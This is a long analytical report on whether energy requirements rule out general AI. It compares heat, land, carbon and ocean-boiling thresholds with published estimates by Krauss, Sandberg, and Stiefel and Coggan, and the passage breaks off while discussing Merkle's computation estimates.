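# Does energy cost rule out general AI?

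## The claim and the energy it would take to make it literally true

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a computer system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Some scientists have argued that it can't be built with digital semiconductor chips and today's training methods because it would need more power than civilisation has. In its strongest wording, the claim is that building a single general AI would devastate the surface of the planet. Whether anyone meant that literally is a separate question from whether it is consistent with the energy figures.

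Researchers have made the claim in several forms. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a digital computer able to match one human brain would use power on the scale of all human consumption. The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan started from detailed computer simulations of brain cells and concluded that energy limits superintelligence, meaning a system well beyond human intellectual ability. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands argued that learning human-like abilities from data is intractable, so the computation would need more resources than could ever be supplied.

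Other papers consider AI computing as a whole rather than general AI. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) identifies the heat from computation as the danger. The subtitle of Zhu and Zhu's sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), includes the words "6.5-Year Countdown". In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how soon growing energy demand would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

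### The multiplication

Most of these arguments are based on one calculation, which multiplies the computation a system needs by the energy used per step and by the number of systems, then compares the result with what the Earth can sustain.

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a terawatt (TW) is a million million watts. Energy statistics usually give yearly totals in exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) or terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt sustained for a year is 31.5 EJ, or 8,760 TWh.

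For computation the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of them per second. FLOP per joule measures how many operations a chip does for one joule, so higher is better. An AI model costs energy at two stages. Training builds the model once and takes a fixed amount of energy, in joules. Inference is running the model afterwards, and it draws power, in watts, for as long as anyone uses it. So there are two sums:

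training energy = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per joule

running power = FLOP/s per system ÷ FLOP per joule × number of systems

Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show how much the energy needed depends on the amount of computation assumed. If a chip does 10¹² FLOP per joule, a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws 1,000 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and ten billion such systems draw 10 TW. Training the system with 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10¹⁵ joules, which a 32-megawatt power station delivers in a year. If the system instead needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a single copy draws 10 TW, half the world's energy use. People who agree entirely about the physics can therefore disagree widely about the claim if they estimate the required computation differently.

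The energy per operation matters just as much. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computation. That is true at the physical limit, which is the case the paper considers, and for any one chip, but not from one generation of chips to the next, because doubling the FLOP per joule halves the heat from the same computation.

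### Three things "rules out" could mean

The claim that energy rules out general AI might mean that general AI is physically impossible, because the energy it needs does not exist or could never be collected. This is very hard to defend as a claim about the Earth's total supply. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the world's seawater holds 15.8 trillion exajoules of fusion energy, which would last about 26 billion years at the present rate of world energy use. No commercial fusion plant exists to use this energy, but the estimate still counts against the claim of physical impossibility.

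Or the person might mean that the energy exists but releasing it would wreck the planet. The strongest wording of the claim should be read this way.

The mildest reading of the claim is that general AI would be too expensive. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, one terawatt of electricity costs about $440 billion a year. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) quotes an International Monetary Fund forecast that puts world output in 2025 at about $209 trillion, so one terawatt would take 0.2% of it, 10 TW about 2%, and 100 TW about 21%. Chips and buildings would add to that. The economic objection therefore becomes serious somewhere in the tens of terawatts. Proving that a system would cost too much at 50 TW would be useful, but it would not show that the system would devastate anything.

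### How much power the world uses now

World energy supply reached 600 EJ in 2025, an average of 19.0 TW, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), published annually by the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. This total includes every fuel for every purpose. Only about a third of it is put to use, such as moving a car or heating a furnace, and the rest is lost.

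Electricity use is much smaller. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, an average of 3.3 TW. The think tank Ember puts it at 31,779 TWh, or 3.6 TW, as reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The two counts probably differ in what they include, such as grid losses, and the gap is too small to matter here. The conversions to terawatts are this report's own arithmetic, as are the calculations that follow unless a source is named.

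Both figures are tiny compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) puts that sunlight at 240 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is about 122,000 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith get nearly the same figure by taking the sunlight that falls on the Earth's disc, 5.47 million EJ a year, and subtracting the 30% that the planet reflects, which leaves 121,000 TW. The Earth absorbs as much energy from the Sun in less than an hour and a half as people use in a year.

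### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of how much heat a technological civilisation can give off before its planet suffers, treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy consumption for technology in general. In a data centre the two are almost exactly equal, because chips do not lift or move anything, and practically all the electricity that enters leaves as heat in air or water.

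Humans use energy at a rate of 19 TW, which is 0.037 watts per square metre when averaged over the Earth's surface. According to NOAA, greenhouse gases now trap an extra 3.59 watts per square metre compared with preindustrial times, a quantity climate scientists call radiative forcing. That is 96 times the heat from all human energy use. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, the forcing from these gases rose by 0.044 watts per square metre, which is more than the direct heat from all human energy use.

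Raising waste heat to 1 watt per square metre would take 510 TW, 27 times present world energy use. Matching the heating from greenhouse gases would take about 1,830 TW. Both figures are for heat, and generating electricity releases extra heat. The Energy Institute estimates that thermal power stations turn 41% of their heat into electricity on average, so each terawatt of electricity they generate releases about 2.4 TW of heat, including the heat given off when the electricity is used. About 210 TW of electricity from fuel-burning or nuclear plants would therefore be enough to reach 1 watt per square metre.

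A global average hides local heating. A data centre that draws one gigawatt and covers one square kilometre gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as midday sunshine in a clear sky. People living nearby may well notice the heat, but at that scale it has no noticeable effect on the planet as a whole.

How much heat would count as devastation? *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) gives two useful marks. A release of 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts (12,000 TW) would warm the Earth by 7 degrees Celsius, and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts (22,000 TW) would warm it by 12. The method is a simple balance. Whatever energy the Earth absorbs or generates it must radiate away, and a body's radiation grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the extra heat fixes the extra temperature:

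extra heat = absorbed sunlight × [(new temperature ÷ old temperature)⁴ − 1]

With 122,000 TW, a present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) and 7 degrees of warming, the formula reproduces the 12,000 TW figure.

The calculation assumes that the Earth's reflectivity and how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere stay fixed. In reality, warming would melt ice and expose darker ground and water, and warmer air would hold more water vapour, which traps heat. The true thresholds are therefore lower, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but they are still thousands of terawatts, hundreds of times the world's total energy use.

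Solar power changes this sum because it adds almost no new heat to the planet's total. Heat counts as new only when the energy would otherwise have stayed locked away, as it does in coal, gas or uranium. Sunlight that lands on a panel would have warmed the ground there anyway. The panel turns about a fifth of it into electricity, which becomes heat at the data centre instead.

Solar panels are dark, so they can absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, pale desert ground reflects 25% of it, and a panel reflects only 5%, then the panel absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, equal to the electricity it delivers. Solar power on very bright ground could therefore add about one terawatt of new heat for each terawatt of electricity, which is still well under half of what a gas or nuclear plant adds. It adds almost no new heat over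 dark soil.

### The "Kelvin limit"

Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin extend the same heat balance much further. They define the Kelvin limit as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, or 100 °C. Their preprint, the source for the July 2026 blog post of that name, contains a striking figure of 67 years.

The derivation is short. Find the extra heat that would hold the planet at 373 kelvin, using the formula above. Assume that energy demand grows by a constant percentage, so that it follows an exponential curve. The waiting time is then

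t = k ÷ r, where k = ln(demand at the limit ÷ demand today)

and r is the yearly growth rate. Starting from a world demand of 633 EJ a year, a little above the Energy Institute's count, they get k = 10.0. At 1% growth the limit lies 1,000 years away. At 15%, which is their figure for the recent growth of AI's power demand, it lies 67 years away.

A k of 10 means that demand has to multiply by about 22,000. World energy use would have to reach about 440,000 TW, three to four times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That limit is far above current use, so the short waiting time comes from the growth rate.

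The model sets the Earth's starting temperature by balancing absorbed sunlight against radiation from a bare sphere, which gives about 255 kelvin. That is the temperature the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect; the actual surface average is about 288 kelvin. Using 288 in the formula halves the limit, to about 220,000 TW. The time to reach the limit falls only from 67 years to 62, because that time depends on the logarithm of the limit.

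The choice of what the 15% applies to matters more. Nachtrieb and Smith give 15% as the growth rate of AI's electricity use, though the series they draw on charts data-centre capacity, and they put AI at 1.5% of world electricity in 2024. But the 67 years come from applying 15% to all the world's energy use, including cars and steel mills. If the same growth starts from the data centres' own consumption, roughly 1.5 EJ a year, k rises to 16 and the wait to about 107 years. *The Kelvin Limit* mistakenly takes the baseline for the 67 years to be the demand of data centres alone, and mistakenly treats that figure as an upper bound. It correctly says that the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before the surface reached boiling point. Growing at 15% from their present size, data centres would take about 87 years to reach the 22,000 TW that corresponds to 12 degrees of warming.

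A cautious reader should not accept any of this as a forecast, since it requires 15% growth every year for most of a century. Nachtrieb and Smith assume growth in their model, and they list several things that could slow it: rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training towards inference, and a shortage of fresh text to train on. The paper is good evidence that no energy use can grow exponentially for long on one planet, but it provides no evidence about how much energy a general AI would need.

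### Land

If the electricity came from sunlight, the damage to the surface would be the panels covering it. In a sunny region that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over nights, winters and clouds, panels that convert 20% give 40 watts per square metre. The whole site yields less per square metre because farms leave gaps between rows to avoid shading, need room for roads and equipment, and lose some power on the way out. A reasonable round figure is 10 watts per square metre of land.

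One terawatt then takes 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland, or 0.07% of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land. Ten terawatts take 0.7%, about the area of Egypt. A hundred take about 7%, slightly more than the area of Canada. A thousand would take 67%, and sunny sites would run out long before that. Panels laid edge to edge would need only a quarter of these areas, so these figures favour the claim.

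"Devastate the surface" would be a fair description at 1,000 TW but not at 10 TW, although even 10 TW would be an enormous construction job. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, solar panels generated nearly 2,700 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.31 TW. That was 600 TWh more than the year before, the largest annual increase the agency has observed for any source outside a rebound from a global shock. Repeating that increase every year would add 1 TW in about 15 years and 100 TW in about 1,500. Solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a constant increase is a pessimistic assumption, but 100 TW is a long way off under any reasonable assumption.

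### Carbon

Gas gives a far lower threshold than either heat or land. Burning 16 grams of methane produces 44 grams of carbon dioxide and about 0.8 megajoules of heat, or 55 million tonnes of CO₂ per exajoule (EJ). A terawatt of electricity for a year is 31.5 EJ. Generating that much at the 41% average efficiency of thermal power stations takes 77 EJ of gas and emits about 4.2 billion tonnes of CO₂. The best modern gas plants reach around 60% efficiency and would emit about 2.9 billion tonnes. Leaks of unburnt methane would add to the warming in both cases.

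The IEA puts worldwide energy-related emissions at more than 38 billion tonnes in 2025. One terawatt of gas-fired electricity would raise them by about 11%, and 9 TW would double them, so serious harm would not require hundreds of terawatts.

Carbon dioxide from gas power also soon causes more warming than the waste heat does. In NOAA's series, the forcing from CO₂ rose from 2.01 to 2.37 watts per square metre between 2015 and 2025, or 0.036 a year, while the world emitted roughly 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year from energy. At that ratio, a terawatt of gas power would add about 0.004 watts per square metre for each year it ran, while its direct heat would stay at 0.005. The accumulated CO₂ would warm the planet more than the heat from the plants and computers after roughly fifteen months, and about 25 times as much after 30 years. Switching the machines off would stop the heat, but much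 of the CO₂ would stay in the air for centuries.

Any version of the claim that rests on waste heat depends on where the energy comes from. If AI ever drew terawatts from fossil fuel, the carbon emissions would cause trouble decades before the heat was worth measuring. If it drew them from the Sun, most of the heat would come from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Direct heating would be the main problem only with very large amounts of nuclear power, fission or fusion, and fusion on that scale is not current technology.

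### Boiling the oceans

Boiling the oceans is the extreme case of devastation, and the energy it would take is easy to calculate. Nachtrieb and Smith use 1,386 million cubic kilometres for the volume of seawater. That is probably the volume of all the water on Earth, about 97% of which is in the oceans, but an error of a few percent doesn't matter here. At 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the mass is 1.39 × 10²¹ kilograms.

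Most of that water is deep and cold, at about 4 °C on average. Warming one kilogram by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, so bringing it to 100 °C takes about 400,000 joules, or 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules for the whole mass. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes another 2.26 million joules, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ joules for the whole mass. The total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, and 85% of it goes into making steam.

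If no heat escaped into space, boiling the oceans dry would take about 6 million years at the world's present power use of 19 TW, or about 960 years with all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Doing it within a century would take 1.2 million TW. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the deuterium in the sea holds enough fusion energy to boil it dry more than 4,000 times.

Some heat would escape, and faster as the planet warmed, which raises the energy required. But the evaporating sea would also fill the air with water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas, and past a certain point sunlight would supply much of the remaining energy. Humanity might therefore not have to supply all of the 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules needed for the boiling.

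### The thresholds side by side

The rows below run from the smallest power to the largest, but the carbon and land rows measure electricity, while the waste-heat rows measure new heat from fuel or nuclear reactions.

| Threshold | Power (TW) | Multiple of world energy use in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3.3 | 0.17 | IEA total, converted |
| Gas-fired electricity that would double energy-related CO₂ emissions | 9 | 0.5 | Arithmetic from IEA and Energy Institute figures |
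| World energy use, 2025 | 19 | 1 | Energy Institute total, converted |
| Solar farms on 10% of all land | 150 | 8 | Arithmetic, assuming 10 watts per square metre |
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre | 510 | 27 | Arithmetic |
| Solar farms on 67% of all land | 1,000 | 53 | Arithmetic, same assumption |
| Waste heat equal to present greenhouse forcing | 1,830 | 96 | Arithmetic from NOAA's figure |
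| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 7 °C | 12,000 | 630 | *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018), without feedbacks |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 12 °C | 22,000 | 1,200 | Same paper |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 6,400 | Arithmetic from NOAA's figure |
| Surface at 100 °C, starting from 288 kelvin | 220,000 | 12,000 | Arithmetic with Nachtrieb and Smith's method |
| Surface at 100 °C, as published | 440,000 | 23,000 | Derived from Nachtrieb and Smith's k of 10 |
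| Oceans boiled dry in 100 years (3.7 × 10²⁷ joules) | 1,200,000 | 62,000 | Arithmetic, no heat lost to space |

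## Estimates that start from simulating a brain in detail

Two published calculations put the power needed by a machine at least as capable as a person between half of present world energy use and 2% of the Sun's output. Both start from the human brain, which runs on 10 to 20 watts, and estimate how much power a digital computer would need to do the same job. The physics is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about what that job involves.

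### Krauss's ten terawatts

Krauss (2015) wrote *What, Me Worry?* in response to the website Edge's question about machines that think. In a short thought experiment, he estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 TW, based on the power computers used at the time. The brain uses about 10 watts, so the computer would need about 10¹² times as much power.

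Krauss then asked how long engineers would need to close that gap. The number of operations per watt had doubled about every three years over the previous decade. At that rate, a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), would take about 120 years. He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could achieve all 40 doublings without changing how computers compute. Apart from logistics, he saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

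Ten terawatts is half of the world's energy use and three times its electricity use. It amounts to 0.02 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, so the heat would not be devastating. But generating that much power from gas would roughly double energy-related carbon emissions.

The 120 years is the time needed to bring the computer's power use down to the brain's 10 watts, but a useful machine doesn't need to use so little power. At Krauss's rate, ten doublings of efficiency would take 30 years and bring 10 TW down to 10 GW, about 0.3% of the world's electricity. Twenty doublings would take 60 years and bring it down to 10 MW, which a small power station can supply.

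### Sandberg's reply

Krauss did not say how much computation he thought a mind performs. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, inferred it from Krauss's figure of 10 TW. He took 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) as the average energy per operation on the computers then in use, which gives 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is more than most published estimates for the brain. Sandberg could find only one estimate in the same range, and it assumes that the brain has far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to single protein molecules. Another collection of estimates had a median of 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would take 25 GW at the same energy per operation, or 400 times less than Krauss's figure.

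Sandberg's average energy per operation, 25 nanojoules, may be too high. He also gives a total of 2.5 TW for all the world's computers, which can't be right for 2016 because it is three quarters of the world's electricity use in 2025. If the 25 nanojoules are too high for the same reason, Krauss's 10 TW implies even more operations per second, which strengthens Sandberg's objection.

An average over all computers is the wrong basis for the estimate, because nobody would build such a machine from old office computers. Sandberg notes that a graphics card of the time, the Nvidia Titan X, did 6.2 trillion operations per second on 250 watts, or 0.04 nanojoules per operation. A machine doing 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on such cards would draw 16 GW, about 1/600 of the estimate based on the average computer.

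Sandberg also disputes the doubling time. He cites a 2011 study of historical trends, which found that the energy per operation halved every 1.57 years. At that rate, forty doublings take 63 years instead of 120. Both rates may be right, because Krauss was describing the most recent decade and the study covered a longer history.

The amount of biological detail in a simulation matters much more than either correction. Sandberg compares two standard models of a nerve cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the currents of ions through the cell membrane and needs about 1,200 FLOP to advance one compartment, a small piece of the cell, by a millisecond. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13. For a brain with 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, the detailed model needs 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with every synapse as a compartment, which is not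 far from what Krauss's figure implies. Running the simple model once per neuron takes 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ignoring the computation needed to pass signals between cells. On Titan X cards, the detailed simulation would draw 38 GW and the simple one 52 kW. These results support Sandberg's remark that anyone who assumes a number of operations per second can get whatever energy figure they like.

Sandberg's main objection is that a person and a machine need not use the same energy for the same mental task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 12 watts, the brain uses 43,000 joules in an hour. A laptop processor that draws 150 watts for a hundred microseconds uses 0.015 joules, about three million times less. Sandberg's explanation is that people sort lists with slow, general-purpose thought, while the computer represents the problem compactly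 and works on it directly. He expects the same to hold for much of what an AI does, unless the human way of thinking is the best way or the easiest to build.

Sorting is an easy case for that argument because computers were designed for such tasks, so it doesn't show that a machine could plan a research project using little energy. Sandberg accepts that nobody can bound the energy needed for thinking until they understand intelligence, so it could be high or low. But Krauss's argument works only if it is high, and Sandberg has rebutted the only reason Krauss gave for thinking so.

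### The equation of Stiefel and Coggan

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, do what Krauss did not and show where their numbers come from. Their target is superintelligence, but they also describe the energy cost as a serious barrier to any general AI made from semiconductors. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence:

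E = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is the number of times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation.
- G is the number of human brains the system has to match.
- s is the factor by which it has to surpass them.

The estimate depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university, which was building a simulation of a mouse brain from biological data, down to the level of molecules. One of its simulations covered 10 million neurons of mouse cortex on hardware that drew 270 kW. Computing one second of brain activity took more than 8 hours, about 30,000 times longer than in a real brain. Eight hours at 270 kW is 7.8 × 10⁹ joules.

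They then scaled the power up by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulated circuit, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain, so the power rises from 270 kW to 2.7 GW. From this they concluded that brains are about 9 × 10⁸ times as energy-efficient as computers. The simulated brain would still run 30,000 times slower than a real one, so they multiplied by that factor too, to get f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

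For s they used 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one and they wanted the machine to stand above people as people stand above chimpanzees. For G they tried two values, a single brain and the world's eight billion:

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.78 × 10²⁴ W

The United States had about 1.2 TW of generating capacity in 2022. The smaller result is about 800 times that, and the larger one more than six trillion times.

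### Checking the numbers

The published value of f, 9 × 10⁸, is four times too large. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, and the published value would be right for a brain that ran on 3 watts. Stiefel and Coggan also state that simulating one second of human thought would take 7.7 × 10¹³ joules. A real brain uses 12 joules in a second, so the simulation would use about 6.5 × 10¹² times as much energy.

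The brain's power consumption should not affect the answer. The factor f is the machine's power divided by the brain's power, and the equation then multiplies f by the brain's power, so the 12 watts cancel. This leaves the power needed to simulate one brain at full speed, which is 2.7 GW × 28,800, or about 78 TW.

The 2020 preprint of this argument, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, which was later revised, used a slowdown of 300,000 instead of 30,000, although eight hours is 28,800 seconds. It also counted eight million brains rather than eight billion, on the grounds that perhaps 1% of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing it. The published paper corrects the slowdown and counts everybody. Both groups are defensible, but switching from one to the other changed the answer a thousandfold.

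That makes G the weakest term in the equation. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by eight billion, although they concede that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one. A system can do the full range of intellectual work people do without matching the combined output of everyone alive. For general AI in that sense, G and s are both 1, and the corrected estimate is 78 TW, four times world energy use.

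Even the 78 TW figure depends on some questionable scaling. The 10 million simulated neurons came from the cortex, which has only about 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Many of the rest are small, simple cells that should take less energy to simulate. The hardware was also inefficient. It was rated at 1,460 trillion FLOP/s on 270 kW, or 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. By the figures the paper quotes, Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when it was written, performed about 15 times as many FLOP per joule.

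Stiefel and Coggan would answer that their figure is a lower bound, because Blue Brain left out a lot of biology, including much of what happens inside single cells and in the glia, the brain's supporting cells. That is a fair point about the energy needed to copy a brain, but it matters for AI only if an AI has to copy one.

### The results as heat

The published result for one brain, 970 TW, comes to 1.9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about half of the present forcing from greenhouse gases. The simple heat balance gives a warming of about 0.6 °C before feedbacks. Generating that power in fuel-burning or nuclear plants would release about 2.4 times as much heat in total, more than the greenhouse forcing. Generating it with solar farms would take around 65% of all land. If the published number were right, a single machine would devastate the surface, mainly through the land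 it used. The corrected value of f lowers the total to about 230 TW and the land to 16%.

With eight billion brains the figures stop making sense as engineering. The result, 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, is 64 million times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Every square metre of the surface would have to shed 15 billion watts. The fourth-power rule for radiation then gives

temperature = (1.5 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 23,000 K

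where 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ is the constant that relates radiation to temperature. That is about four times as hot as the surface of the Sun. The same power would boil the oceans dry in eight minutes. Correcting f cools the surface only to about 16,000 K.

Eight billion human brains together run on 96 GW. By one calculation, a simulation of all their neurons would need 2% of the Sun's output to match them. This shows that nobody should try to build a superintelligence by simulating everyone's neurons, but no one was planning to use that method.

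### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan's whole argument depends on the premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing computation of the same order of complexity in the same time. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

They exclude "shortcuts", such as 20,000 lines of very clever code. They argue that clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable, and so are not truly intelligent. They do not count success at a limited task, such as solving a maze or writing text, as evidence against their view. They accept that a machine need not reproduce the brain's exact structure, but insist that its components must have input and output relationships about as complex as those of real neurons. A real neuron computes in its branches as well as its cell body, and changes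 in its genes and proteins affect how it responds. They say that the highly simplified neurons used in many models "will certainly not suffice".

The cart analogy fails because physics sets a minimum amount of work for moving a cart up a hill, whereas the number of steps needed to solve a problem depends on the method. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better method produces the same list with about 20 million. There may be some minimum amount of computation for human-level thought, but measuring one method that uses a lot of computation doesn't establish what that minimum is.

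Estimating the energy general AI needs from a detailed brain simulation can give a figure that is far too high. The same method would fail for a pocket calculator. Engineers can simulate a calculator's circuits transistor by transistor, but the simulation takes vastly more computation than the sums the calculator performs. Someone who treated the simulation's energy use as the energy needed for arithmetic would wrongly conclude that it is impractical for computers to add.

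A better defence of the premise comes from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy. Sandberg reports that an average firing rate above about three spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the brain has. Natural selection should therefore have removed any computation that served no purpose, and what remains may well be necessary. But selection mainly reduces processes that use a lot of a living cell's energy. A protein uses almost none when it changes shape, however many operations a computer needs to simulate the change. Much of the cell's machinery also exists to keep the cell alive and let it grow from the inside, which chips don't need to do.

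Stiefel and Coggan estimate that an emulation, which reproduces what a brain does without the precise biology, might use a thousandth of the energy of a simulation. They give no derivation. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it, but their own numbers contradict that for a single brain. A thousandth of 970 TW is just under 1 TW, which is less than the US generating capacity they use as their yardstick.

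| Case | f | G | s | Power (TW) | Watts per square metre of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain, as published | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1 | 3 | 970 | 1.9 |
| One brain, f corrected | 6.5 × 10¹² | 1 | 3 | 230 | 0.46 |
| One brain, f corrected, human level only | 6.5 × 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 78 | 0.15 |
| One brain, as published, with the factor of 1,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| One brain, f corrected, human level, with the factor of 1,000 | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
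| Eight billion brains, as published | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10⁹ | 3 | 7.8 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Eight billion brains, f corrected, with the factor of 1,000 | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ | 3 | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁶ |

The factor of 1,000 is near the low end of what seems possible. Replacing the Hodgkin–Huxley model with Izhikevich's saves a factor of about 90, and Sandberg thinks special-purpose hardware could save another factor of ten to a hundred. Together, those changes would save a factor of 900 to 9,000 while still modelling every neuron.

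Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. They write that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the US produces in a year, "based on what we currently know about its computations". They mention that Blue Brain has since disbanded, and they use the result to argue for research into hardware and software that borrow from biology. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, also find that brains learn and adapt on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. Both papers make a good case that engineers can learn from the brain how to save energy. But a general AI could be far less efficient than a brain and still be affordable to run.

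### Newer and cheaper simulations

Brain simulations have become much faster since the Blue Brain run. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) describes a detailed model, in which each neuron is a tree of interacting compartments, and reports about 32 seconds of computing time for each second of brain activity, compared with 30,000 for Blue Brain.

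Fugaku is a far larger machine, so energy is the fairer comparison. If it drew 30 MW, roughly its power at full load, each simulated second took 9.6 × 10⁸ joules. That is about 107 joules per neuron, compared with 780 for Blue Brain. At that rate, simulating 100 billion neurons in real time would take 11 TW, close to Krauss's figure. The two models differ in detail, so not all of the sevenfold drop is real progress, but an estimate that falls from 78 TW to 11 TW when the simulation changes is weak evidence of a hard limit.

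Simulations with simple neurons have already reached human scale. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine was the fastest in the world on TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, and TOP500 gives its power as 42.2 MW when running a standard benchmark. At the same power per node, the nodes used in the simulation would draw about 34 MW.

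The main part of the run took roughly 3,000 seconds. A human-sized network running at full speed would need about 0.1 TW if the run covered one second of brain activity, or 0.01 TW if it covered ten. Either figure is hundreds or thousands of times less than the 78 TW that follows from Blue Brain, about the saving Stiefel and Coggan allowed for emulation.

Arithmetic accounts for little of that power. The nodes could in theory do 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that peak. Feng and colleagues explain that most neurons are silent at any moment and that their connections are scattered across memory, so the processors spend much of their time fetching data and exchanging tiny messages. Today's AI models mostly multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, which suits this hardware much better. Stiefel and Coggan measured f on a brain simulation, one of the workloads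 that chips handle worst, but they present it as the inefficiency of chips "executing AI algorithms".

None of this shows that a simulation that uses little energy would think. *CerebroSim* uses the simplified kind of neuron that Stiefel and Coggan reject, and its synapses never change, so the network cannot learn. The team said it aimed to reproduce the activity of a resting brain, with and without epilepsy. A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex can run on the centre's supercomputer. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny's view that matching a brain's size is not enough to make a simulation of the brain.

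Detailed models can also run successfully and still leave out or misrepresent much of the biology, as Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex simulation, told GeekWire. No simulation of either kind has yet done any of the intellectual work that defines general AI. Their measured energy use therefore shows only how much energy it took to imitate neurons, and estimates of the energy that intelligence requires have to rest on other evidence.

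## How much computation a general AI would need

A functional estimate is an estimate of the computation needed to do what a brain does, without copying its biology. Two such estimates for the human brain, made 31 years apart, range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 4,000 to 40 million times less than the 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s that Sandberg inferred from Krauss's ten terawatts. If the two estimates are roughly right, running one general AI would take little power. Training one could take far more. If the highest training estimates were right and nobody improved on the methods of 2020, the claim of planetary devastation would be literally true.

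### Merkle's three estimates

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made an early estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He first multiplied about 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second, which gives 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. The firing rate is probably too high, since it is about three times the limit that Sandberg reported.

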